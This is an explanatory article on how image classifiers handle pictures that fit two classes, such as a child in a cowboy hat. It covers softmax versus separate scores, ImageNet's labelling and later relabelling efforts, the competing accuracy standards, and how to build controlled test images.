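# How image classifiers label pictures that fit two training classes

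## What a border case is and how a classifier produces a label

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture with a class from a fixed list, such as "child" or "cowboy hat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers using example pictures with known labels. A standard classifier returns one class per picture, which works well enough for a photograph of a single dog on a lawn. A border case is an image that shows features of two training classes, so there is some reason to choose either label. For example, a picture of a child wearing a cowboy hat is a border case for any classifier that has both "child" and "cowboy hat" as classes.

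Harvard Art Museums publish machine-generated data about their collection online, including scores from several commercial tagging services for a real photograph of this sort. In October 2023, Clarifai scored "child" at 99.8 out of 100 and "cowboy hat" at 93.6. In February 2022, Imagga had scored "cowboy hat" at 100 and "child" at only 13.8. Google's service scored "hat" at 91.7 and "child" at 51.9 on the same day as Imagga.

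These scores are out of date, because companies replace their models. The museum has since added descriptions from language models such as Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. According to Harvard Art Museums' *About the AI Explorer*, the services don't disclose their algorithms or training data, so an outsider can only guess why Imagga's score for the child was so low.

The matching catalogue entry appears to be Harvard Art Museums' *Untitled (boy in cowboy costume holding gun)*, a photograph of about 1950 by the Americans Lucian and Mary Brown. The entry has a different list of Clarifai tags from the same day in 2023, with "child" at 98 and no "cowboy hat", so the two lists probably come from two image files, perhaps two exposures or two scans. The "cowboy hat" tag may be missing only because Clarifai returns just the top twenty tags unless the user asks for more, as Clarifai's *prediction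 parameters* explains. The twentieth tag on that list scored 81.9, so a "cowboy hat" tag with a score of 80 would have been left out.

None of the services had to choose between "child" and "hat", so their scores should not be read as two verdicts for the hat and one for the child. Fourteen of Clarifai's twenty tags for the first image score above 90, which would be impossible if the scores were shares of a single total. Imagga gives every tag its own confidence from 0 to 100 and warns that a tag below 30 is more likely to be irrelevant. By that standard, its 13.8 for "child" is doubtful, but so is its 26.3 for "person". Google Cloud also gives each label a separate confidence score. Separate outputs can contradict each other: Microsoft's face analysis classified the sitter as a seven-year-old male, while its captioning tool produced "a little girl that is standing in the grass". Keeping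 only the top tag would have given "child" for Clarifai, a tie between "cowboy hat" and "hat" for Imagga, and "plant", scored at 93.2, for Google.

### From pixels to one label

A standard classifier has to choose one class, partly because of how its training data is labelled. ImageNet is the collection of photographs that researchers have used most for this work. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, and each image has a single class number as its label. The collectors searched the web for pictures of each class, then paid people to check that each picture showed an example of it. Since this check didn't rule out other objects, a photograph labelled "cowboy hat" may also contain a second object whose class would be an equally good label. ImageNet also has plain labelling errors, which are a different problem.

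The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. It passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers before it. The layers near the end produce a list of features, which are numbers that rise when some pattern is present in the picture. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger things, perhaps a curved brim or a face. The network learns these features during training because they help it get the training labels right.

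The last layer turns the features, after a step that pools them over the whole picture, into one raw score per class. This raw score is the logit. For a class *k* it is

*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ₁*f*₁ + *w*ₖ₂*f*₂ + … + *b*ₖ

where the *f*'s are the features, each *w* is a weight for how strongly that feature counts for or against the class, and *b* is a constant. A brim-like feature might have a large positive weight for "cowboy hat" and a weight near zero for "child". A picture with a clear face and a clear brim can therefore give both classes a high logit. In this sum the classes do not yet compete.

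Competition enters with the next step, the softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

Softmax divides each class's exponential by the sum over all *n* classes, so the results are positive and sum to one. The program then takes the class with the highest probability as its label. This is also the class with the highest logit, because the exponential keeps the order of the logits, so softmax affects the label only through training. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the stored label, which lowers the combined probability of the other classes because the total is fixed. If a training picture of a child in a hat has the stored label "cowboy hat", every adjustment for that picture pushes the logit for "child" down, even though the picture contains a child.

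A classifier can instead treat each class as a separate yes/no question. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), converts a single logit into a score between 0 and 1 without reference to any other class. Google's *Neural networks*, a page from the company's machine-learning course, notes that softmax scores must sum to 1, while separate sigmoid scores need not. An older Google course page states that softmax assumes each example belongs to exactly one class. Softmax therefore suits a picture of a single pear, orange or apple, while a bowl of mixed fruit calls for a separate yes/no model per class. The picture of the child in the cowboy hat is like the bowl because it fits more than one class.

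The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how a classifier with three classes handles two pictures. Picture A clearly shows both the child and the hat, and picture B shows an empty field.

| Class | A: logit | A: softmax | A: separate score | B: logit | B: softmax | B: separate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | 4 | 73.0% | 98.2% | −2 | 73.0% | 11.9% |
| cowboy hat | 3 | 26.8% | 95.3% | −3 | 26.8% | 4.7% |
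| dog | −2 | 0.2% | 11.9% | −8 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The separate scores are high for "child" and "hat" in picture A and low for every class in picture B. The softmax columns are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and every logit in B is exactly six below its counterpart in A. Both pictures are labeled "child" at 73 percent. The 27 percent for the hat in picture A reflects the hat's logit being one point lower than the child's, not doubt about whether there is a hat. A one-point gap gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 whatever the picture contains.

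Feeding the logits of a trained softmax network into a sigmoid doesn't fix this. Softmax training determines the differences between logits but leaves their overall level more or less free, so the separate scores would mean little. The network has to be trained from the start to make a separate yes/no decision for each class, ideally on images that carry all their labels. Some commercial tools let the customer choose whether the classes exclude each other. Clarifai's *Visual Classifier*, a guide to training one's own model, turns on a setting named "Concepts Mutually Exclusive" for a model that tells pants from shorts. The setting should be off for classes such as children and cowboy hats, which can appear in the same picture.

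### Three kinds of border case

The picture of the child in the hat is a co-occurrence, meaning that it contains two separate objects, one from each class. Either label is true, so a classifier that outputs "cowboy hat" is right about what is in the photograph, even if the user wanted the label for the other object. Whoever designs the test has to decide beforehand whether to count any true label as correct or only the label of the main object.

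In a cue conflict, a single object carries the cues of two classes. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known example with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. They combined a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to produce a cat-shaped animal with an elephant's hide. A ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet, labelled the original cat "tabby cat" with 71.1 percent and the skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4 percent. For the combined image, it gave "Indian elephant" 63.9 percent, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4 percent and "black swan" 9.6 percent. The other 997 classes, including every breed of cat, shared the remaining tenth of a percent or so.

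Here the two labels are not both true, because there is one animal and it cannot be a cat and an elephant. Nor is there a real animal to settle the question. The usual standard is what people call it, and people go by shape and call it a cat. So the network's answer counts as wrong by a human standard, in a way that "cowboy hat" for the photograph of the boy does not. Some artificial images lack even that standard. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, use the term cue conflict more loosely, for pictures that combine simple shapes, textures and coloured circles on a black background. Each of their training classes is a pair of such features, and a test picture may put a plus sign from one class beside a blue circle from another. By the training definitions the picture belongs to neither class. The label then tells the experimenter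 which feature the network follows, and there is nothing for it to be right or wrong about. (They also object that in the cat-and-elephant images the texture covers the whole picture while the shape takes up only part of it.)

An image is ambiguous when people are unsure which class its object belongs to. *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* (Giunchiglia, Diao and Bagchi, 2023) separates this problem from that of several objects in one picture. Its ImageNet examples include two similar views of water and shore, one labeled "seashore" and the other "lakeside". The water in each was either sea or lake, but the picture may not show which, and then nobody could confidently choose a label from the picture alone. Another example, "sports car" and "convertible", seems to me a poorer fit, since a car can be both. Annotators who disagree about such a car may be sure what it is, and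 differ only because they must choose one of two correct labels.

The distinction matters most when the scores are close. An even softmax split between two classes is sensible for the shoreline because it matches the evidence. For the child in the hat, the same split is an artefact of the competition between classes, since both objects are certainly there and two separate scores could both have been near 100 percent. For the cat with elephant skin, it would mean that shape and texture influenced the scores about equally, which is a finding about the network but still falls short of what people see. The output doesn't indicate which of these situations applies, so whoever runs the test has to know what sort of image went in.

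### What the list of classes rules out

A classifier can only output a name on its list of classes. ImageNet's list, which Hugging Face reproduces in full, has "cowboy hat, ten-gallon hat" as number 515 but no class for a child, a boy, a girl or a person in general. Only three of the thousand classes are kinds of people: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. The list also includes "cowboy boot", "holster", "revolver" and "rifle", so a standard ImageNet model can label the boy in the Harvard photograph by his outfit but not as a child. The classes most closely related to children are for bibs, cribs and diapers. If such a model labels a hundred pictures of children in cowboy hats "cowboy hat", the result doesn't show whether it favours hats over children, because testing that requires a network trained on both classes.

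A training set can contain many pictures of something it has no class for. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, marked every face they could find in the collection, using a face detector and then paid workers to correct its output. They found at least one face in 243,198 images, or 17 percent of the total. In the 49 clothing classes, the share was 58.9 percent. ImageNet therefore has many pictures of people that are labeled by what they are wearing. A network trained on these images may well treat a face as mild evidence for a garment, since the two so often appear together.

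Longer lists relax the limit. By late 2024, Harvard Art Museums' *Statistics* had counted 4,541 different terms among Clarifai's tags for the collection, 8,149 among Google's and 9,582 among Imagga's, and all three vocabularies include both "child" and some word for the hat. But with softmax, a longer list can split probability between near-synonyms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a list contains "child", "boy" and "cowboy hat", and that their logits for a photograph are 4, 4 and 4.5. Softmax yields 27 percent for "child", 27 percent for "boy" and 45 percent for "cowboy hat". The label is "cowboy hat", although the two words for the child together have more than half of the probability.

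## Deciding which label is correct when both classes are present

Suppose a dataset has classes for both "child" and "cowboy hat", and its photograph of a child in a cowboy hat is labeled "cowboy hat". Most people notice the child first. Whether a classifier is wrong to answer "child" depends on the scoring standard, and researchers use at least four.

The most common standard accepts only the dataset label. A looser one accepts any valid label, meaning any class on the list that applies to something visible in the picture. Some researchers accept only the label of the dominant object, the one a person notices at once. The strictest standard requires every valid label, so an answer that omits the hat or the child is incomplete.

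The table shows whether three answers to the photograph pass each standard, assuming the photograph contains no other classes on the list. Most of these standards expect a single label, so in the table, "both" passes a single-label standard only if each of the two labels would pass alone.

| Standard | "child" | "cowboy hat" | "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the dataset label | wrong | right | wrong |
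| Match any valid label | right | right | right |
| Match the dominant object | right | wrong | wrong |
| Name every valid label | incomplete | incomplete | right |

Every answer is correct under two standards and wrong under the other two. Under a more lenient rule, where one correct label is enough, a program could list every class and never be wrong. The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest for image classifiers, used a limited form of this rule. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), programs submitted a list of labels for each image, and the organisers scored each list by the label that best matched the dataset's. When the lists contain five labels, the resulting score is called top-5 accuracy.

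### How ImageNet's pictures got their labels

Most published accuracy figures for image classifiers depend on ImageNet's labels. To find pictures for each class, ImageNet's organisers searched several image search engines for the class's names in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They added a broader word to some queries, such as "dog" to "whippet", and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The query therefore determined a picture's label before anyone had looked at the picture.

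Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, checked the results. They saw sets of candidate pictures with a definition of the class, and the instructions encouraged them to accept a picture regardless of clutter or the number of objects. A picture needed a convincing majority of votes to enter the dataset.

A picture's dataset label depends on which search found it, because no one compared two labels. If a search for "cowboy hat" turned up the photograph of the child, workers would correctly confirm that it showed a cowboy hat. If a search for "child" had found it instead, they would have confirmed the child just as readily, and the dataset label would be "child".

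Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five errors, a precision of 99.7 percent. That is a good result, but the workers had only answered whether the object was there, and people say yes to that question rather easily. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues repeated the yes/no task with several possible labels for each picture. For nearly 40 percent of pictures, workers confirmed some other label at least as often as the dataset label. A second object explains some of these cases, but workers often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, even when they saw only one object.

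### What people name when they can choose

The same team then asked people to choose between labels. They used 10,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the held-out pictures on which researchers usually score networks, taking ten from each class. Nobody can keep a thousand classes in mind, so the team first collected the five best guesses of ten networks for each picture and added the dataset label, which gave about 14 possible labels per picture. The yes/no task left only a few of these. For the 6,761 pictures where a label other than the dataset's was still plausible, up to nine annotators then picked one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one.

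Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those, or 30 percent, most annotators named a main object other than the one in the dataset label.

Networks matched the dataset label about ten percentage points less often on the multi-object pictures. When Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the picture, the gap nearly disappeared. Most of the gap therefore came from networks naming a different object in the picture. Top-5 accuracy also counts such answers as correct, but it counts many other answers as correct too. For more recent networks, only about a fifth of the answers that top-5 scoring changed from wrong to right involved a second object. Many of the rest were probably mistakes about a single object.

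For the 650 pictures with a different main object, networks still predicted the dataset label far more often than a random choice among the objects would have done. One example is the class "pickelhaube", the German spiked helmet. Its pictures often show a soldier in full dress, and annotators tended to name "military uniform" as the main object, yet networks answered "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues think the networks had probably learned that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while spiked helmets are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform". A uniform would then count partly as evidence for the helmet. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the helmet has distinctive, easily detected features. Accuracy figures can't separate the two explanations, but removing the helmet from the pictures and measuring how often networks still answer "pickelhaube" could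 help.

The child in the cowboy hat is a very similar case, because the hat is distinctive but the child is larger and more noticeable. If the dataset's "cowboy hat" pictures usually show someone wearing the hat and its "child" pictures seldom include one, a network can gain accuracy by choosing "cowboy hat" whenever both appear, even if people notice the child first.

### ReImageNet

Several groups have since relabelled the validation images. The most thorough relabelling is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues presented in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 pictures, drew a box around each object they had to label, and could give one object several labels. They worked on groups of related classes, and before labelling a class they looked through its pictures and wrote a working definition. Software suggested boxes and labels,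 which they could accept or ignore.

Under the new labels, 33.3 percent of the pictures have more than one valid label and 3.8 percent show no listed class. About 12 percent of the original labels are wrong. This includes the 3.8 percent, because no listed label could be right for those pictures. The other 8 percent or so show a listed class, but their original labels name something else.

The error rate of 12 percent is far higher than the organisers' 0.3 percent, probably because the checkers differed in what they knew. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that the validation pictures for "canoe" show only kayaks, and that the class "tiger cat" includes many tigers, although "tiger" is a separate class. A worker who sees a kayak beside the word "canoe" may well accept the label, while someone who has studied the classes and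 their definitions is stricter. Expertise in the subject also matters. ReImageNet's annotators changed one picture's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a very similar snake, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

ReImageNet's main score applies the any-valid-label standard. For image *i*, let *L*ᵢ be the set of valid labels. The set of accepted labels, *A*ᵢ, contains everything in *L*ᵢ and any class that means the same as a member of *L*ᵢ, such as "notebook computer" for "laptop". If *p*ᵢ is the network's single answer, then

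*a*ᵢ = 1 if *p*ᵢ is in *A*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise

accuracy = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*

where *n* counts only the images that have at least one valid label. As an invented illustration, take a test of four pictures. The network answers "child" for the child in the hat and "notebook computer" for a laptop, and both answers earn a point. It answers "dog" for a cat and gets nothing. The fourth picture shows no listed class and drops out, so the accuracy is 2/3.

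An earlier formula from the same group would have given 3/4. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) studied 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and counted any answer as correct when a picture had no valid label. Such pictures made up 4.3 percent of the set. A network that was right on 80 percent of the others would have scored 80.9 percent under that rule. The effect is small, but it means scores from the two studies aren't quite comparable.

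### Which networks gain from the new labels

Some networks gain much more than others from the switch to ReImageNet's labels. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the ten networks that Volkov and colleagues tested, excluding pictures with no listed class. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are general models that handle text and pictures, SigLIP 2 learned from pictures paired with text, and EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's own training labels. The last column covers the 2,763 pictures with exactly one valid label and a wrong dataset label.

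| Network | Dataset label | Any valid label | Any valid label, where the only valid label differs from the dataset label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 45.7 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 35.6 |

GPT-5.4 gains five points and EVA-02 almost nothing. EVA-02's training labels came from the same search-and-confirm procedure as the validation labels, so it could have learned which of several objects the procedure tends to label, as well as the procedure's typical mistakes. EVA-02 is far ahead overall, but on pictures with a wrong dataset label it scores more than ten points below GPT-5.4.

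EVA-02's steady total also obscures changes in its results on individual pictures. In the earlier study of 625 classes, it scored about 90 percent under either set of labels, but Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that it was right under both on only 84.4 percent of the pictures. It lost credit on nearly 6 percent of them and gained it on about as many others. Some of the gains came from pictures without a valid label, which count as correct automatically.

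Better labels narrow the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 from about 19 points to 14. Part of the remaining gap may come from the test method. GPT-5.4 answered in its own words, and a separate program converted each answer to the class with the most similar name, which can pick the wrong class. Some of the five-point reduction may also come from bias in the labels. In a second round of checking, still unfinished at publication, the annotators could see suggestions from models of the same general kind as GPT-5.4, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that such suggestions may nudge people towards certain labels.

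The pattern from 2020 still holds. When any valid label counts as correct, EVA-02 scores 91.5 percent on pictures with one valid label and 91.1 percent on pictures with several. GPT-5.4 scores 77.9 and 77.2 percent.

### Why the counts of multi-label pictures differ

Estimates of how many ImageNet pictures have several valid labels range from about 11 percent to 38 percent, even though they cover essentially the same photographs. Two other groups also collected new labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) introduced ReaL ("reassessed labels") and the any-valid-label score that ReImageNet later adapted. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) used trained labelers to label 40,000 images, half of them from ImageNet's validation set.

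| Effort | Validation images covered | Share with several valid labels | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% | Raters judged labels that networks proposed, for 24,889 of the images |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | Trained people gave each image all its labels |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | Annotators chose one label per object from a short list |
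| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | Trained annotators boxed the objects that stood out |
| Kisel and colleagues (2026) | 31,250 | 37.9% | Trained annotators labelled every object they could find |

The figure for ReaL is low because Beyer and colleagues kept the dataset label, without showing the picture to raters, whenever all six networks used to generate candidate labels predicted it. This saved half the work and is reasonable for finding wrong labels, but it is a poor way to find second labels. If all six networks predicted "cowboy hat" for the child in the hat, the picture would be recorded as having one valid label, and no rater would consider a label for the child. Among the pictures that raters did see, about 29 percent had several labels, close to ReImageNet's figure. The two groups of pictures are not alike, however, since raters saw only those for which at least one network's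 prediction differed from the dataset label.

Studies also differ in what they count as a second label. Tsipras and colleagues allowed one label per object. In ReImageNet, a woollen cardigan is both "cardigan" and "wool", and an agaric is automatically also a "mushroom". Of ReImageNet's 16,666 multi-label pictures, 912 have no second box with its own label, so their multiple labels do not come from separate objects. The choice of classes probably matters too. The study of 625 classes left out most wild animals, and a photograph of a bird on a branch is less likely to include another listed object than a photograph of a desk is.

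The biggest difference may be how thoroughly annotators searched each picture. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object that belonged to a listed class. The annotators found a minivan and its wheel in a picture of a balloon, and a sock in a picture of a fountain. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and people could recognise them only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. The labels came to depend on each annotator's patience, so the team changed the instruction to cover only objects that stand out when a person first sees the picture. They attribute their high multi-label rate partly to the earlier instruction, which suggests that some labels for tiny objects are still in the data.

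Relabelling projects also disagree about individual pictures. Kisel and colleagues (2024) compared earlier projects and found that more than half of the validation images had been reviewed by at least two of them, but only 33 percent of the whole set had identical labels in every project that reviewed them. Scoring a network against "all valid labels" therefore means using one team's view of what is worth labelling.

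### Testing the standards

Using the original dataset label requires no new labeling, but it counts a correct answer as an error when the classifier names the other object in the picture. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet (2024)* found that missing labels for other objects explain up to 60 percent of the apparent errors of some networks. Judged by the ReaL labels, the original labels are right only 90.0 percent of the time, and two networks had done slightly better than that by 2020.

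Accepting only one label per picture can also distort comparisons between test sets. ImageNetV2 is a second set of pictures collected in the same way as the original, and networks match its dataset labels 11 to 14 percentage points less often. Researchers have usually taken the drop to mean that networks cope poorly with new pictures. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 networks and found a much smaller gap once they counted every valid label as correct, because more of the newer pictures show several objects.

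A network can also score well under this standard by learning the labelling habits of the people and search engines behind the dataset. To look for such habits, Beyer and colleagues imagined a classifier that knows all the valid labels of a picture and picks one at random. It would match the dataset label for the child in the hat half the time. In the class "desktop computer", 87 percent of the pictures also show a monitor and 78 percent a keyboard, and the random classifier would match only 29.9 percent of the labels. Two of the best networks of the time matched 71.1 percent. Across 253 classes with frequent overlaps, the best networks also matched more labels than the random classifier would.

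Beyer and colleagues describe this as overfitting to biases in the labels, but that description may not fit some pictures. If the photographs that come up for "desktop computer" tend to have the computer in the middle, a network that names the central object will beat random picking without overfitting to label biases. The 650 pictures from the study by Tsipras and colleagues are better evidence of overfitting, because most people thought the dataset label missed the main object in those pictures, and networks still predicted that label.

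Accepting any valid label removes the penalty for true answers and the reward for guessing which true answer the dataset records, but it also makes scoring more lenient. One ImageNet picture of a computer mouse also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a desk, a printer and an iPod, and a network that names any of them gets full marks. Scores in ReImageNet hardly rise with the number of valid labels. EVA-02 scores 90.7 percent on pictures with two labels and 92.3 percent on pictures with six or more. Volkov and colleagues suggest that pictures with many labels tend to be complex scenes full of small objects, and that this difficulty cancels the advantage of having more targets.

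Accepting either label as correct is a bigger problem when the question is how a network treats two particular classes. Suppose there are 100 photographs of children in cowboy hats. One network labels them all "cowboy hat", another labels them all "child", and a third gives each label to half of them. All three score 100 percent, so the score can't show whether a network is unable to recognise any child who wears a hat.

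One remedy is to crop pictures so that each contains exactly one labelled object and only one label is correct. Volkov and colleagues made 38,628 such crops, keeping as much of each object's surroundings as possible. EVA-02 scores 91.4 percent on whole pictures and 77.8 percent on these crops. But the method leaves out objects whose boxes overlap. The box around a child normally includes the hat on the child's head, so the crops exclude the kind of case at issue here.

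Counting the dominant object's label as correct comes closest to what a person expects of a single label. Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, give the example of a picture that people call "stage" and ImageNet labels "electric guitar". They argue that the main object is the one whose visible features carry the most information, and cite 1976 experiments on categories by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues. Those experiments mainly concern how specifically people name one thing, such as "chair" rather than "furniture", so they only indirectly support a claim about which of two things in a picture people will pick.

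In ReImageNet, annotators use their judgement to mark objects as "dominant" if a person would notice them immediately. A tiny hockey puck can have the mark, while a doormat that fills most of a picture doesn't. A picture may have several dominant objects, or none. The threshold for dominance is very close to the one for labelling an object at all, since annotators were already supposed to label only what stands out on first viewing. When annotators disagree about dominance, the split in their opinions can be used as the target, as it can for ambiguous images.

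Only 668 of the 16,666 multi-label pictures have a dominant object marked. On those pictures, GPT-5.4 names the dominant object 78.1 percent of the time and EVA-02 76.7 percent, much closer together than on any other measure. Size is easier to record than dominance, but it is a doubtful substitute. Across all the multi-label pictures, the ten networks name the largest object only about 50 to 59 percent of the time. The two sets of pictures differ, so these figures don't directly show that networks follow dominance more than size. In the example of the child in the hat, the child is both the larger and the dominant object, unless the photographer has moved in close on the hat.

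Of the four standards, only naming every valid label requires a classifier to identify both the child and the hat. A softmax network can't output "both", but testers can use its ranking of the classes instead. Anzaku and colleagues count the valid labels of a picture, *k*, and compare them with the network's *k* highest-ranked classes. For the child in the hat, *k* is 2, so "child" and "cowboy hat" have to take the top two places in either order. A network that gives the child 73 percent and the hat 27 percent passes. If "dog" comes second, the network has found one of the two labels, and a tester can give it half credit or none.

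This method's weakness is that the tester supplies *k*. A network in use would have to determine how many labels a picture has, and the ranking doesn't provide that number. Anzaku and colleagues therefore offer the method as a diagnostic tool and not for deployment. Training with a single label per picture also does little to make a network rank a second correct label second. Beyer and colleagues found that second and third guesses were valid much less often than first guesses, though far more often than chance would predict.

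This standard also depends more than any other on complete labels. If the annotators overlooked a belt, the test penalizes a network for ranking "belt" above "child", even though the belt is in the picture. The trouble with socks and minivans in ReImageNet suggests that no list of everything in a photograph will ever be complete, so a tester has to decide where to stop labeling and state that limit. This is easy for a test on two classes, because annotators only have to check each picture for a child and for a cowboy hat.

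### Choosing a standard for a purpose

A researcher who wants to compare a new network with published results generally has to report how often its predictions match the dataset label, since nearly all older figures use that measure. Adding the any-valid-label score from ReImageNet takes almost no extra work, and a large difference between the two scores is informative. The dataset label is also the right standard when it matches what the user wants. If a shop photographs its hats on children and labels each picture with the product for sale, "cowboy hat" is the right answer and "child" is useless, however noticeable the child is.

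Any-valid-label scoring suits a tool that suggests tags for a photo collection, where any correct tag is useful. It is also a sensible default for general comparisons of networks, because it doesn't favour those that learned ImageNet's labelling patterns by training on its labels.

If people will see a single label and take it as a description of the picture, the dominant object is the better target. For example, parents who search a sorted family album for photographs of their child don't expect to find them filed under hats. To identify the dominant object, the tester should ask several people what they notice first and set aside the pictures on which they disagree.

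For some uses, one correct label isn't enough. A service that must find every photograph of a child, perhaps to apply stricter privacy rules, fails if it returns only "cowboy hat" for one of them, even though that label is true. The tester needs every valid label for each picture, or at least a complete record of which pictures show a child, and should report the share of the pictures of children that the classifier finds.

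Both labels are correct for the photograph of the child and the hat, so marking answers right or wrong doesn't show which class a network favours. A better measure is how often the network gives each label across many pictures in which annotators have confirmed that both the child and the hat are present.

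## Building test images that combine two classes

Suppose a tester collects 100 web photographs of children in cowboy hats, and the network labels 80 of them "cowboy hat". The count shows which label the network chooses more often, but not why. The hats may have been large or near the centre, or most of the pictures may have come from rodeos. To separate these explanations, the tester has to control what goes into each picture.

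### The procedure

The test starts with two classes from the network's list that a person can tell apart in the same picture. For example, "child" and "cowboy hat" work if the network has learned both, but synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook computer" don't.

The tester then shows the network each object alone. If the network can't recognise a particular hat on a plain background, its failure to answer "cowboy hat" when a child wears that hat isn't evidence that it favours the other class. Geirhos and Michaelis ran this check for their cat-and-elephant images and replaced any source picture that one of their four networks got wrong.

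After combining the two objects, the tester changes one factor at a time, such as the size of the hat, its position or the background. The same child and the same hat should appear in every version so that the pictures can be compared directly.

For every picture, the tester records the label and the scores of both classes. The most useful number is the gap between the two logits:

gap = *z*(hat) − *z*(child) = ln(*p*(hat) / *p*(child))

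where the *p*'s are the softmax probabilities. Between these two classes, the winner changes only when the gap crosses zero. If shrinking the hat reduces the gap from 3 to 0.5, the label is still "cowboy hat", and a test that records only labels will miss the effect. The rank of each class is also worth keeping, because a losing class in second place is a different result from one in fortieth place.

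There are three common ways to get pictures that combine two classes.

| Method | What the tester controls | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | Which pictures to include and, in staged ones, where the objects are | Nothing in the image, but size, position and setting tend to vary together |
| Pasted objects | The size, position and background of each object | Edges, light and shadow, and sometimes the plausibility of the scene |
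| Style transfer | Which class supplies the shape and which the surface | Outlines, and the background, which also takes on the texture |

### Photographs and controlled scenes

Natural photographs are the test images most like those a classifier will be used on, but the results are hard to interpret. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) includes a photograph of a cat and a dog that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, labelled "cat". A map of the regions that contributed to that label covered the dog as well. This suggests that CLIP doesn't distinguish the two animals properly, but the photograph can't show whether the label was "cat" because of the cat's size, its position or something else.

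Staged photographs make better test images. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) used photographs of an object placed on, beside or under a table or chair. Each model chose from four answers: the object, the furniture, both, or a wrong answer of similar length. A large version of OpenAI's CLIP correctly chose "both" for 94.2 percent of the pictures with the object on the furniture, and for 76.7 percent of those with the object beside or under it. A smaller model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, scored 65.7 and 10.5 percent on the same two groups. All 17 models did worse when the object was off-centre.

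A table may shade or partly hide an object moved under it. To isolate the effect of position, Chew and colleagues also put single objects of a fixed size on textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a grid or in the outer ring. Accuracy was still lower in the outer ring. In a portrait of a child, the hat is usually near the top of the frame, so its position alone could make a classifier less likely to recognize it.

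The effect of an object's size is hard to isolate. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) used scenes of two to five objects, one clearly larger than the rest. The model had to choose between a correct caption and one that misnamed a single object. An OpenCLIP model chose correctly 99.7 percent of the time when the wrong caption misnamed the largest object, and 76.8 percent when it misnamed a smaller one. However, the correct caption named the largest object first in the first condition and last in the second, so word order may account for some of the 23-point drop. A further analysis points to size as the main cause, but it covers a different kind of classifier, one built from an image generator.

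*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) controls for background well by putting all 33 of its classes on the same set of backgrounds, so a classifier can't infer the class from the setting. Testing with the background removed shows little about how a network handles a misleading one. On 20 ImageNet classes, Fathi and colleagues measured OpenCLIP's accuracy at 97.5 percent with the original backgrounds, 97.1 percent with no background, and 90.1 percent with a background of conflicting texture.

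### Pasted objects

Pasting lets the tester choose the size and position of the added object. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, used it to test object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label each box. They cut an elephant out of one photograph along its outline and pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room. In several places a leading detector of the time failed to detect the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant "chair". Detections elsewhere in the room also changed, with a cup and a book disappearing from the output and the label on a chair changing to "couch".

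To see how common this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels and compared the detector's boxes before and after. They counted boxes as matching if they scored at least 0.5 out of 1, a fairly loose criterion. The detections of the original objects changed at 20.6 percent of the positions, often because the pasted object covered something. At positions where it covered no other detected object, the figure was 4.5 percent. Pasted objects can therefore affect detections at a distance, but they do so much less often than the living-room pictures suggest.

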